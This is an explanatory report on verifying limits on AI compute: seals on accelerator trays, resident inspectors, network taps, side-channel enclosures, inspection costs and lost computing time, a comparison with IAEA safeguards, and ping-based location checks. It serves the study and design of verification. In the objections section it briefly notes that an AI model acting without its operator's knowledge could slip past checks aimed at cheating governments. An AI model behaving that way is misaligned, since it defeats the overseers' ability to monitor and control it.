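Inspectors can also monitor what enters and leaves a building. The INF Treaty allowed the United States to station up to 30 inspectors at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union to do the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made a permitted one that resembled it. The Americans watched the gates around the clock and could check vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20, but they had no general right to enter the plant. Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START I until that treaty expired in December 2009, and New START did not include it.

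Even this simple arrangement led to disputes. In March 1990 the Soviets moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two governments still disagreed about how to use the machine.

At a data center, door control would mean recording the serial number of every tray entering or leaving through the loading dock. With seven repairs a day, about seven trays would come in and seven would go out, which is easy to handle. A delivery of 10,000 accelerators would contain 2,500 trays, and recording them at one minute each would take about 42 hours of work. The operator might have to wait for its hardware, and inspectors would learn how fast the site was growing.

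Door control works well for enforcing a limit on the number of accelerators, because whole trays are hard to carry out unnoticed. It works less well against tampering, which may need only small parts and tools. An operator could also alter trays with parts that were already inside the data center.

### Inspectors stationed at the site

Resident inspectors can respond to a broken seal within minutes and visit any rack without notice. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people, so keeping two on duty takes about ten. At an illustrative $250,000 a year each, including housing, the team would cost $2.5 million a year, or about 0.05% of the price of the site's racks. The operator would also have to provide escorts.

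Few inspectorates would have enough staff to keep resident inspectors at many sites. Ten people each working 220 days a year would spend 2,200 days at one data center, while the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field for verification worldwide in 2023.

Resident inspectors also learn more about the operator than seals or cameras reveal, because they hear conversations, notice new customers and see which halls are busy. Over time they may become too friendly with the staff, or stop looking closely at work they have watched hundreds of times. Rotating them regularly would help with both problems, but more people would then know the site.

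### Resealing after repairs

How often repairs break a seal depends on what it encloses. With 2,500 tray repairs a year spread randomly across the site, the numbers would be:

| What each seal encloses | Seals at the site | Repairs behind each seal per year | Seals unbroken after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tray | 25,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| One rack | About 1,400 | 1.8 | 17% |
| Eight racks | About 174 | 14 | Almost none |

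Seals on racks would be quicker to install, but most would break within a year, and work on cables and power supplies would break more of them. Seals on trays are therefore better for a site that repairs its own equipment.

A workable rule would let technicians open trays without waiting for an inspector, as long as they film the work:

1. The technician logs the tray's serial number, its seal number and the reason for the repair.
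2. A fixed camera records the intact seal and a new code from the inspectors, so that the operator can't reuse an old film.
3. The technician breaks the seal and does the work in view of the camera.
4. The technician closes the tray, applies a numbered seal supplied by the inspectors and photographs it. A replacement tray gets the same treatment before it goes into the rack.

If an emergency or a camera fault prevents filming, the tray should go on a list for inspectors to open.

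The filming and sealing might add ten minutes to each repair, or about 70 minutes a day across the site. Reviewing 2,500 films at ten minutes each would take about 417 hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working year. Having two inspectors watch each repair for an hour would instead take 5,000 inspector-hours a year, or about three full-time inspectors if every repair could wait for the day shift.

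A film may not show a small alteration, so inspectors should also open a small sample of the repaired and replacement trays. Suppose an operator wants to alter 1,000 chips, which fill 250 trays. If it can't get past the seals, it has to alter them during repairs. Those 250 trays are 1% of all trays at the site but 10% of that year's 2,500 repaired and replacement trays. Opening 22 of the 2,500 gives a 90% chance of finding an altered one, if inspectors recognize every alteration.

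Inspectors who doubt the seals need to open more trays, including some with intact seals. This table shows how many would keep the overall chance of detection at 90%:

| Inspectors' confidence that the operator can't defeat the seals | Repaired or replaced trays to open | Trays to open from the whole site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 90% | 44 | 10 | 54 |
| 75% | 44 | 99 | 143 |
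| 50% | 44 | 166 | 210 |

Inspectors would also check the seals on several hundred other trays, to deter the operator from breaking them. Checking 459 seals at one minute each would take less than eight hours and give a 99% chance of finding a broken one if the operator had opened 1% of the trays.

The savings are large only if inspectors trust the seals. If they were only 50% confident in them, they would open nearly as many trays as they would without any seals, so independent testers should try to defeat the seals before inspectors reduce the sample.

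### Monitoring the cables instead of the chips

Cankaya's 2026 proposal for low-trust verification would avoid examining accelerators in depth. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world, and send inspectors only hashes of it. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on site. Each side provides its own computers, which repeat the calculation and compare results before anything leaves.

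Altering an accelerator then helps a cheater much less, because its output still has to pass a tap and match the repeated calculation. Inspectors can concentrate on the taps, their cables and any route around them. Some of these parts are simple enough for both sides to check. One kind of optical splitter, which copies a signal, is made of glass fibres fused together, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Parts that have to be destroyed to be examined should be easy to swap, so that a laboratory can take one at any time.

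Cankaya gives two reasons for not relying on trusted chips. Researchers have shown that a factory could hide a malicious change without adding circuits or altering the layout, which makes the change nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have also tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. According to *If you can't trust, then verify*, an outside summary of the proposal, its premise is that rivals can agree to physical inspection but probably not to sharing trusted chips.

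The proposal replaces trust in chips with heavy physical security. Inspectors would continuously monitor the outside perimeter, the taps' cables, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. They would also check random samples of the seals, sensors and parts that control data flow. Cankaya expects seals and cameras to help but not to give full assurance against a capable state, so the equipment needs physical monitoring during use, perhaps by guards. The added equipment should cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally less than 1%, and take weeks or months to deploy.

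MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates part of that cost. It describes metal enclosures around groups of eight racks, with filters and sensors to stop data from bypassing the taps. Parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. For the 174 groups at a site with 100,000 accelerators, that comes to $6 million to $26 million, not counting guards and inspections. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built and attacked a prototype of this design.

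The enclosures have doors for maintenance, and at seven repairs a day across the site, somebody would open one every few hours. Each opening is a chance to carry in an undeclared device. MIRI therefore proposes opening some servers to look for hidden hardware, and possibly taking a few apart completely, though it is unsure whether a complete teardown would favour the inspectors or the cheater. A teardown of ten racks would leave tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment disassembled or destroyed. Under the proposal, inspectors would have less need to study accelerators' circuits but would still need to open trays.

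### Objections to the proposal

One commenter on the version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute* posted on the forum LessWrong objected that the system can't work if a government builds data centers that the other side doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed, but considered this a separate problem that needs a political solution more than a technical one. The objection applies equally to seals, cameras and opened trays.

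Another commenter argued that repeating calculations exactly would be a huge burden, because one unpredictable component in the software could change the result. Cankaya, who had tested this, replied that common software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for finished models but not for training. Cankaya suggested starting with finished models and auditing new models after they are trained, until methods for checking training itself are ready. This would leave a serious gap in any agreement that limits training.

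Training across several data centers is also difficult to monitor, because so much data passes between them and the links are hard to secure. Cankaya expects larger sites to make such training less necessary, and suggests monitoring randomly chosen links if a company insists on training this way.

The objection about false alarms seems harder to answer. The system may use AI programs to judge whether a calculation was permitted, and these will sometimes flag innocent work. A cheater could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore the alarms. Cankaya proposes to settle such cases through agreed steps for investigating a mismatch, but the draft doesn't specify the steps. Technicians will also break some seals by accident, but this is a milder problem because inspectors can settle most doubts by opening the tray.

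One commenter also asked about an AI model that misbehaves without its operator's knowledge. The model's traffic could pass every check because the operator would have reported it honestly, and the threat of punishment might not deter the model as it would a government. The proposal's threat model covers only cheating by governments and companies.

Another paper suggested starting with a cheaper method, using operating data that cloud companies already collect. This data can roughly indicate whether a cluster is training a model or serving users. A result of "potentially training" wouldn't prove a violation, but it could trigger an inspection.

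## How many inspections an operator could bear

An operator with 100,000 accelerators could let inspectors open 1% of them each year and lose less than 0.1% of its computing capacity, provided the trays are pulled in a few planned stops. With the same planning, inspecting 10% a year would still take away less capacity than large training jobs already lose to ordinary failures. Poor planning can multiply the loss by about twenty, so operators have more to gain from negotiating the timing of the stops than the number of trays.

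### A year's loss of computing time

The site has 25,000 trays of four chips each, which together could provide 876 million GPU-hours a year. Inspecting 0.1% of the trays means opening 25, about this site's share of a worldwide program looking for 10,000 altered chips. Inspecting 1% means opening 250, slightly more than the 230 needed for a 90% chance of detecting tampering with 1% of the site's chips. Inspecting 10% means opening 2,500, enough for the same chance of detecting tampering with 0.1% of the chips.

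The table gives each loss as a share of the year's capacity. The figures for stops are based on the assumption that one training job uses every chip and takes 15 minutes to restart.

| Source of the loss | GPU-hours at the 1% rate | 0.1% (25 trays) | 1% (250 trays) | 10% (2,500 trays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each tray is out for 24 hours | 250 × 4 × 24 = 24,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| Each tray idles its 72-chip rack for 24 hours | 250 × 72 × 24 = 432,000 | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
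| Twelve planned stops of the whole site | 12 × 100,000 × ¼ = 300,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| A separate stop for every tray | 250 × 100,000 × ¼ = 6.25 million | 0.07% | 0.7% | 7% |

The stops add to the hours that trays or racks stand idle. Counting both, an operator inspecting at the 1% rate loses 324,000 GPU-hours in a well-planned year, or 0.04% of capacity. If every inspected tray idles its rack and forces its own restart, the operator loses 6.7 million GPU-hours a year, or nearly 0.8%.

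How long each tray stays out hardly matters, because restarts account for more than 90% of the well-planned total. Keeping all 250 trays out for five days instead of one would raise that total only to 0.05% of the year's capacity. Inspectors could avoid most of the loss by waiting for restarts that would happen anyway, which would leave only the 24,000 GPU-hours of idle trays. Pulling trays without warning from a running job would be the worst arrangement. Each removal would then lose about 53,000 GPU-hours, including the work that the job has to repeat, and 250 removals would lose 1.5% of the year's capacity.

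The freeze on moving hardware also reduces capacity. If ten crews work around the clock and each needs two hours per tray, inspecting 250 trays takes 50 hours. The site would normally replace about 15 failed trays in that time, and each replacement would be delayed by about a day on average. Even if each failed tray idled a whole rack during the delay, the loss would be around 27,000 GPU-hours, or 0.003% of the year's capacity. At the 10% rate, with the work split over twelve visits, the loss would be about 0.025%.

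### The bill in dollars

A crew of two inspectors, a technician and an escort spends eight person-hours on a tray if the cold plates stay on. The inspectors' pay can be roughly gauged from *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, which estimated that American export enforcement needed another 48 positions and $18.4 million a year. That is about $383,000 per position, or $218 an hour for someone who works 220 eight-hour days. If the technician and the escort each cost an illustrative $150 an hour, the crew costs about $1,500 per tray.

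The budget below values computing time at $5.45 per GPU-hour. It assumes that one opened tray in a hundred becomes unusable, at $217,000 per tray, and that a laboratory destroys two chips a year to check the factory's work.

| Cost | 0.1% (25 trays) | 1% (250 trays) | 10% (2,500 trays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trays out for a day | $13,000 | $131,000 | $1.3 million |
| Twelve planned stops | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
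| Crews | $37,000 | $370,000 | $3.7 million |
| Damaged trays | $54,000 | $540,000 | $5.4 million |
| Two destroyed chips, with laboratory time | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $2.1 million | $3.1 million | $12.4 million |

A year of the site's computing would rent for about $4.8 billion. The 1% program would cost roughly 0.06% of that, and the 10% program roughly 0.26%. The 0.1% program covers only 25 trays, so two stops would be enough instead of twelve, which would reduce its total cost to about $800,000.

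If each removal also idles a rack for a day, the 1% program costs $5.3 million and the 10% program about $35 million. A separate restart for every tray would raise the cost of the 1% program to about $35 million, even if the racks kept running. Valuing computing time at the operator's own hardware cost of $1.24 per GPU-hour would cut the cost of the stops by more than three-quarters.

Damage is the least certain item, and the table leaves out its most expensive form. A returned tray with a hidden fault can interrupt a large job repeatedly, as seven machines at Meta did about five times each. If one in a hundred of the 250 inspected trays went back into the main job with a fault like that, they would cause about a dozen sudden halts. The job would lose about 660,000 GPU-hours, worth $3.6 million, which is more than the whole budget for the 1% rate. The operator can largely avoid this by running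 less critical work on inspected trays for a few weeks before returning them to the main job.

A field trial would be useful mainly for measuring the damage rate. If technicians opened and refitted 300 trays without breaking any, that would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A site this size should have about 500 spare trays, so it could run the trial on those without disturbing running jobs, except to borrow some rack space for testing the trays afterwards. At $1,500 per tray, the labour would cost about $450,000. The trial would also replace the two-hour estimate with measured times.

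### Losses that operators already accept

Large training jobs lose far more time to failures and maintenance than planned inspections would take. Large jobs at ByteDance, Meta and Google have spent 93–97% of their time training. At a site with 100,000 chips, losing even 3% of a year means losing 26 million GPU-hours, about 80 times what a well-planned inspection program would use at the 1% rate. Restarting the job separately for each of the 250 trays would add almost a quarter to that loss, and an operator could reasonably object to that.

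Inspections would also add few stops to those operators already make. Meta planned 47 stops in the 54 days of its Llama 3 run, a pace of about 318 a year, so twelve inspection stops a year would add 4%. The increase in hardware handling would be larger. A site that already swaps 2,500 trays a year for repairs would make 10% more swaps at the 1% inspection rate and double its swaps at the 10% rate.

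These comparisons show how much loss operators can endure, but operators may not agree to the same loss from inspections. They put up with failures because they can't prevent them, and they schedule maintenance because it makes their machines work better. An operator gains little directly from an inspection unless it also wants to find foreign tampering or needs the result to keep a license. A regulator should therefore expect operators to resist losing 0.04% to inspections, even though they lose a hundred times as much to broken hardware.

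An inspection that barely changes a site's average availability can still breach a customer's contract. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 44 minutes of downtime a month, enough for one planned 15-minute stop, but a promise of 99.99% allows only about four minutes. A customer who rents a single tray and loses it for 24 hours gets only 96.7% availability that month. Cloud contracts commonly exclude scheduled maintenance from the calculation, but that exclusion may not cover a tray that inspectors selected only an hour earlier. To avoid a breach, the operator could give the customer another tray, or the law could treat an inspection as an excused interruption.

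### Training sites, inference clouds and shared halls

A frontier training site, where one job may use most of the chips, loses the most from a badly timed stop, but it also has the most routine stops that inspectors could use. At the 1% rate, inspectors would need about five trays a week, which the operator could leave out of the job at its next restart. At the 10% rate, they would need about seven trays a day, as many as the site already replaces for repairs. The operator could bear that rate if the rest of each rack kept running. If every removal idled a whole rack, the 0.5% loss would justify redesigning the job to run on incomplete racks.

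An inference cloud has no site-wide job to restart, so the disruption depends on how many chips stop serving users at once. Suppose each copy of a model fills a rack and inspectors make twelve visits a year. At the 1% rate, a visit takes about 21 trays and may idle 21 racks, or 1.5% of the site. At the 10% rate, a visit takes about 208 trays from about 190 racks, and losing 14% of the site for a day could leave too little capacity for busy hours. Spreading the same inspections evenly over the year would idle only about seven racks at a time, or 0.5% of the site.

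In a hall with many tenants, the burden is small on average but uneven. At the 1% rate, a tenant renting one rack would have a tray selected about once every five or six years, and one with 1,000 accelerators would have two or three selected every year. Each selection may mean telling the tenant, moving its work and protecting its data. Compensation could also exceed the value of the lost computing. If a contract gave a tenant renting a whole rack 10% off its monthly bill when the operator missed an availability target, one day's interruption would cost the operator about $29,000 in credits, compared with $9,400 for the lost computing time.

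For these halls, a regulator might do better with a slightly lower rate and a standing right to take more trays when something looks wrong. It could also plan for the operator to move tenants to spare capacity, which would keep most interruptions short. Training sites instead need inspectors to match their timing to the job and take as many trays as possible at each stop.

### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

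In 2023, Baker examined whether governments would accept the cost of a worldwide inspection program, which a single site's budget doesn't show. Baker compared AI chip inspections with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which states already accept. The comparison uses three measures and counts the AI burden as "roughly similar" if it is less than ten times the nuclear burden.

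The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker cites estimates that the world has 100 to 1,000 large data centers, only some of them with advanced AI chips, and an analyst's claim that the number had doubled in five years. At the IAEA's rate, an inspectorate could visit each of 1,000 data centers almost three times a year.

Baker then counts the items inspectors examine. The IAEA checked 25,000 seals a year. Its inspectors also took full inventories of most of the 700 facilities under safeguards, which comes to 140,000 items if they visited 80% of the facilities and examined 250 items at each. For AI, Baker assumes a pool of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. Inspectors would then need to make between 58,000 and 580,000 examinations a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation.

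The number of examinations would grow with the pool of chips, but Baker argues that the world economy would have to grow too. Even at $1,000 each, 2.5 billion chips would already cost about as much as the world spends on research and development. If spending on chips rose to 20% of world output, the number of examinations per dollar of output would rise at most eightfold.

The third measure is lost output. Nuclear energy sales make up 0.4% of world product, and Baker assumes that the average facility loses two days a year to inspections, so the loss is 0.002% of world product. For AI, Baker assumes that AI chips produce the entire world economy, which is deliberately extreme. If a violation needs 10,000 chips, inspectors must examine 0.023% of all chips each year, whatever the size of the pool. If each examination idles 100 chips for a day, the loss is 0.023% × 100 ÷ 365, or 0.006% of world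 product, three times the nuclear figure. Baker warns that all these numbers rest on extremely rough approximations.

Baker's assumption that each examination idles 100 chips is fairly accurate for current racks. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, Baker's rate means about 23 examinations a year, which can all be done during a single planned stop. The table changes only one of Baker's assumptions, the number of chips that each examination idles.

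| What one examination interrupts | Chips idle for a day | Loss of world product |
|---|---|---|
| One tray | 4 | 0.0003% |
| One tray, plus its share of one planned stop | 49 | 0.003% |
| One rack | 72 | 0.005% |
| Baker's assumption | 100 | 0.006% |
| One rack, plus its share of one planned stop | 117 | 0.007% |
| One tray, plus a 15-minute restart of the site | About 1,050 | 0.07% |

Baker's figure is therefore about right for a well-run inspection that idles racks. It is too high by a factor of two if the racks keep running, and too low by a factor of ten if inspecting each tray forces a very large job to restart. Such restarts mattered less in 2023, when the largest jobs used far fewer chips.

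The assumption that AI chips produce the whole economy has a much larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that the five biggest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. If all of them rented for $5.45 an hour, they would earn about $950 billion a year, less than 1% of world economic output. On that basis, Baker's loss falls from 0.006% to under 0.0001%, well below the nuclear figure. It would still be below that figure if the number of chips had since tripled.

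The estimate's assumption about how many chips a violation needs is weaker. Baker notes that PaLM, a large language model that Google announced in 2022, was trained on about 6,000 chips for two months. That equals about 1,000 chips for a year, a tenth of Baker's threshold. To catch a run that small, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many chips and interrupt ten times as much work. As chips get faster, the same forbidden computation will also need fewer of them.

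Counting items also makes chip inspections look easier than they are, because nuclear items take less time to check. IAEA staff spent 14,302 days in the field in 2023, or about 40 minutes for each of Baker's 165,000 items, though the figures are from different years and inspectors do other things on their visits. Two inspectors who spend two hours on a tray use four hours of labour, about six times as much. Baker's comparison is therefore stronger on lost output than on labour.

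### Ping-based location checks

If a rule concerns only where chips are, software can replace most physical inspections. In 2026, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared physical inspections with ping-based location verification, which times a chip's replies to trusted servers. It found the pings more cost-effective and recommended adding a small number of physical inspections.

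In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the three researchers behind the comparison. The researchers first judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Inspections by mail, inspections by video and inventory software fell short on security. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

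Other cost estimates help explain this one-sided result. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Grunewald estimates that auditors would charge at most about $2.5 million a year to monitor a million chips by visiting data centers, or about $3,000 a visit at 70 inspections a month. At that rate, four years of visits would cost $10 million, ten times the upper estimate for pings. A ping system can also check every connected chip repeatedly, while an auditor sees a few on each visit.

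The setup cost doesn't include following up suspicious replies, which could take considerable work if many chips lose their connection for innocent reasons. Feldgoise acknowledges that pings have serious limitations, and according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Both sources favour using inspections to follow up on leads.

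CSET's result applies to diversion but not to tampering, because a chip that someone has altered but left in its rack will still answer a ping from the right place. Pings also depend on the chip's firmware and signing key being genuine, which an opened-tray examination checks. Comparing the two methods for tampering would require knowing how likely each is to reveal an altered chip, and for a ping that chance may be close to zero.

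The result suggests that inspectors' time would be better spent opening trays than checking chip locations. At Grunewald's prices, auditing the location of 100,000 chips by visits costs about $250,000 a year. If pings checked most locations instead, nearly the same amount, about $220,000 at the rate used above, would pay the inspectors needed to open 250 trays. The operator would still have to bear the stops and any damage.

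### What runs out first

Lost computing time is the constraint least likely to limit the number of inspections. If the racks kept running, technicians could pull each of the site's 25,000 trays for one day a year, and the chips would lose only 0.27% of their annual capacity. But at two hours per tray, the inspections would require about 57 full-time inspectors at that one site, plus the operator's technicians and escorts.

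Skilled staff will therefore probably be the first limit on a domestic program that opens trays. At a site with 100,000 chips, the 1% rate takes about 125 inspector-days a year. A physical inventory at a large nuclear facility takes a comparable effort, up to ten inspectors for 7 to 14 days, according to an IAEA publication that Baker quotes. But twenty million chips would fill 200 sites of this size, and inspecting them all at the 1% rate would take 25,000 inspector-days a year, almost twice what the IAEA spent in the field in 2023. A rate of 0.1% would need only 2,500 days. Lifting the cold plates would double the 25,000 days needed at the 1% rate.

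Hiring enough inspectors would be harder than funding them. The 25,000 days correspond to about 114 full-time inspectors, who would cost around $44 million a year before training and preparation. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for fiscal year 2027, but according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* even this would not fully close the bureau's resource gap. The bureau now makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, and Grunewald's plan would need 840 visits to cover just a million AI chips. Private firms would make those visits, and 6 to 14 government staff would run the program. Private auditors could ease the shortage of inspectors sooner for location checks than for tampering checks, because counting servers takes much less training than recognising an altered board.

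Better hardware would help more than hiring more inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checks for tampering as easy if the chips are already tamper-evident. If inspectors could read a reliable seal on the chip's package in a minute, without pulling the tray, 250 trays would take about four hours instead of 500 crew-hours. Vendors would have to design such packages years in advance, and today's accelerators would stay in service in the meantime.

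For alterations inside the package, laboratory capacity runs out much sooner than staff. Even if the laboratory images only one layer of the safeguard's circuits, one microscope can handle just 6 to 45 chips a year. Imaging one chip from each of 250 trays at a single site would take between 5 and 41 microscope-years and cost about $31 million in compensation. A regulator can check a few chips from each production batch this way, but it can't use laboratories to look for rare alterations made by an owner.

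Secrecy also limits inspections, but this limit depends little on the number of trays. An operator or government that won't let outsiders near its machines will refuse to have even one tray inspected. Once the two sides have agreed on how to clear the memory, cover the neighbouring racks and keep images on site, inspecting another tray reveals little more. Between rival states, secrecy is therefore likely to stop inspections before a shortage of staff does. Where domestic law lets a regulator compel access, the operator could easily bear an inspection rate of 1%, and the regulator would probably run short of inspectors well before the operator ran short of computing time.
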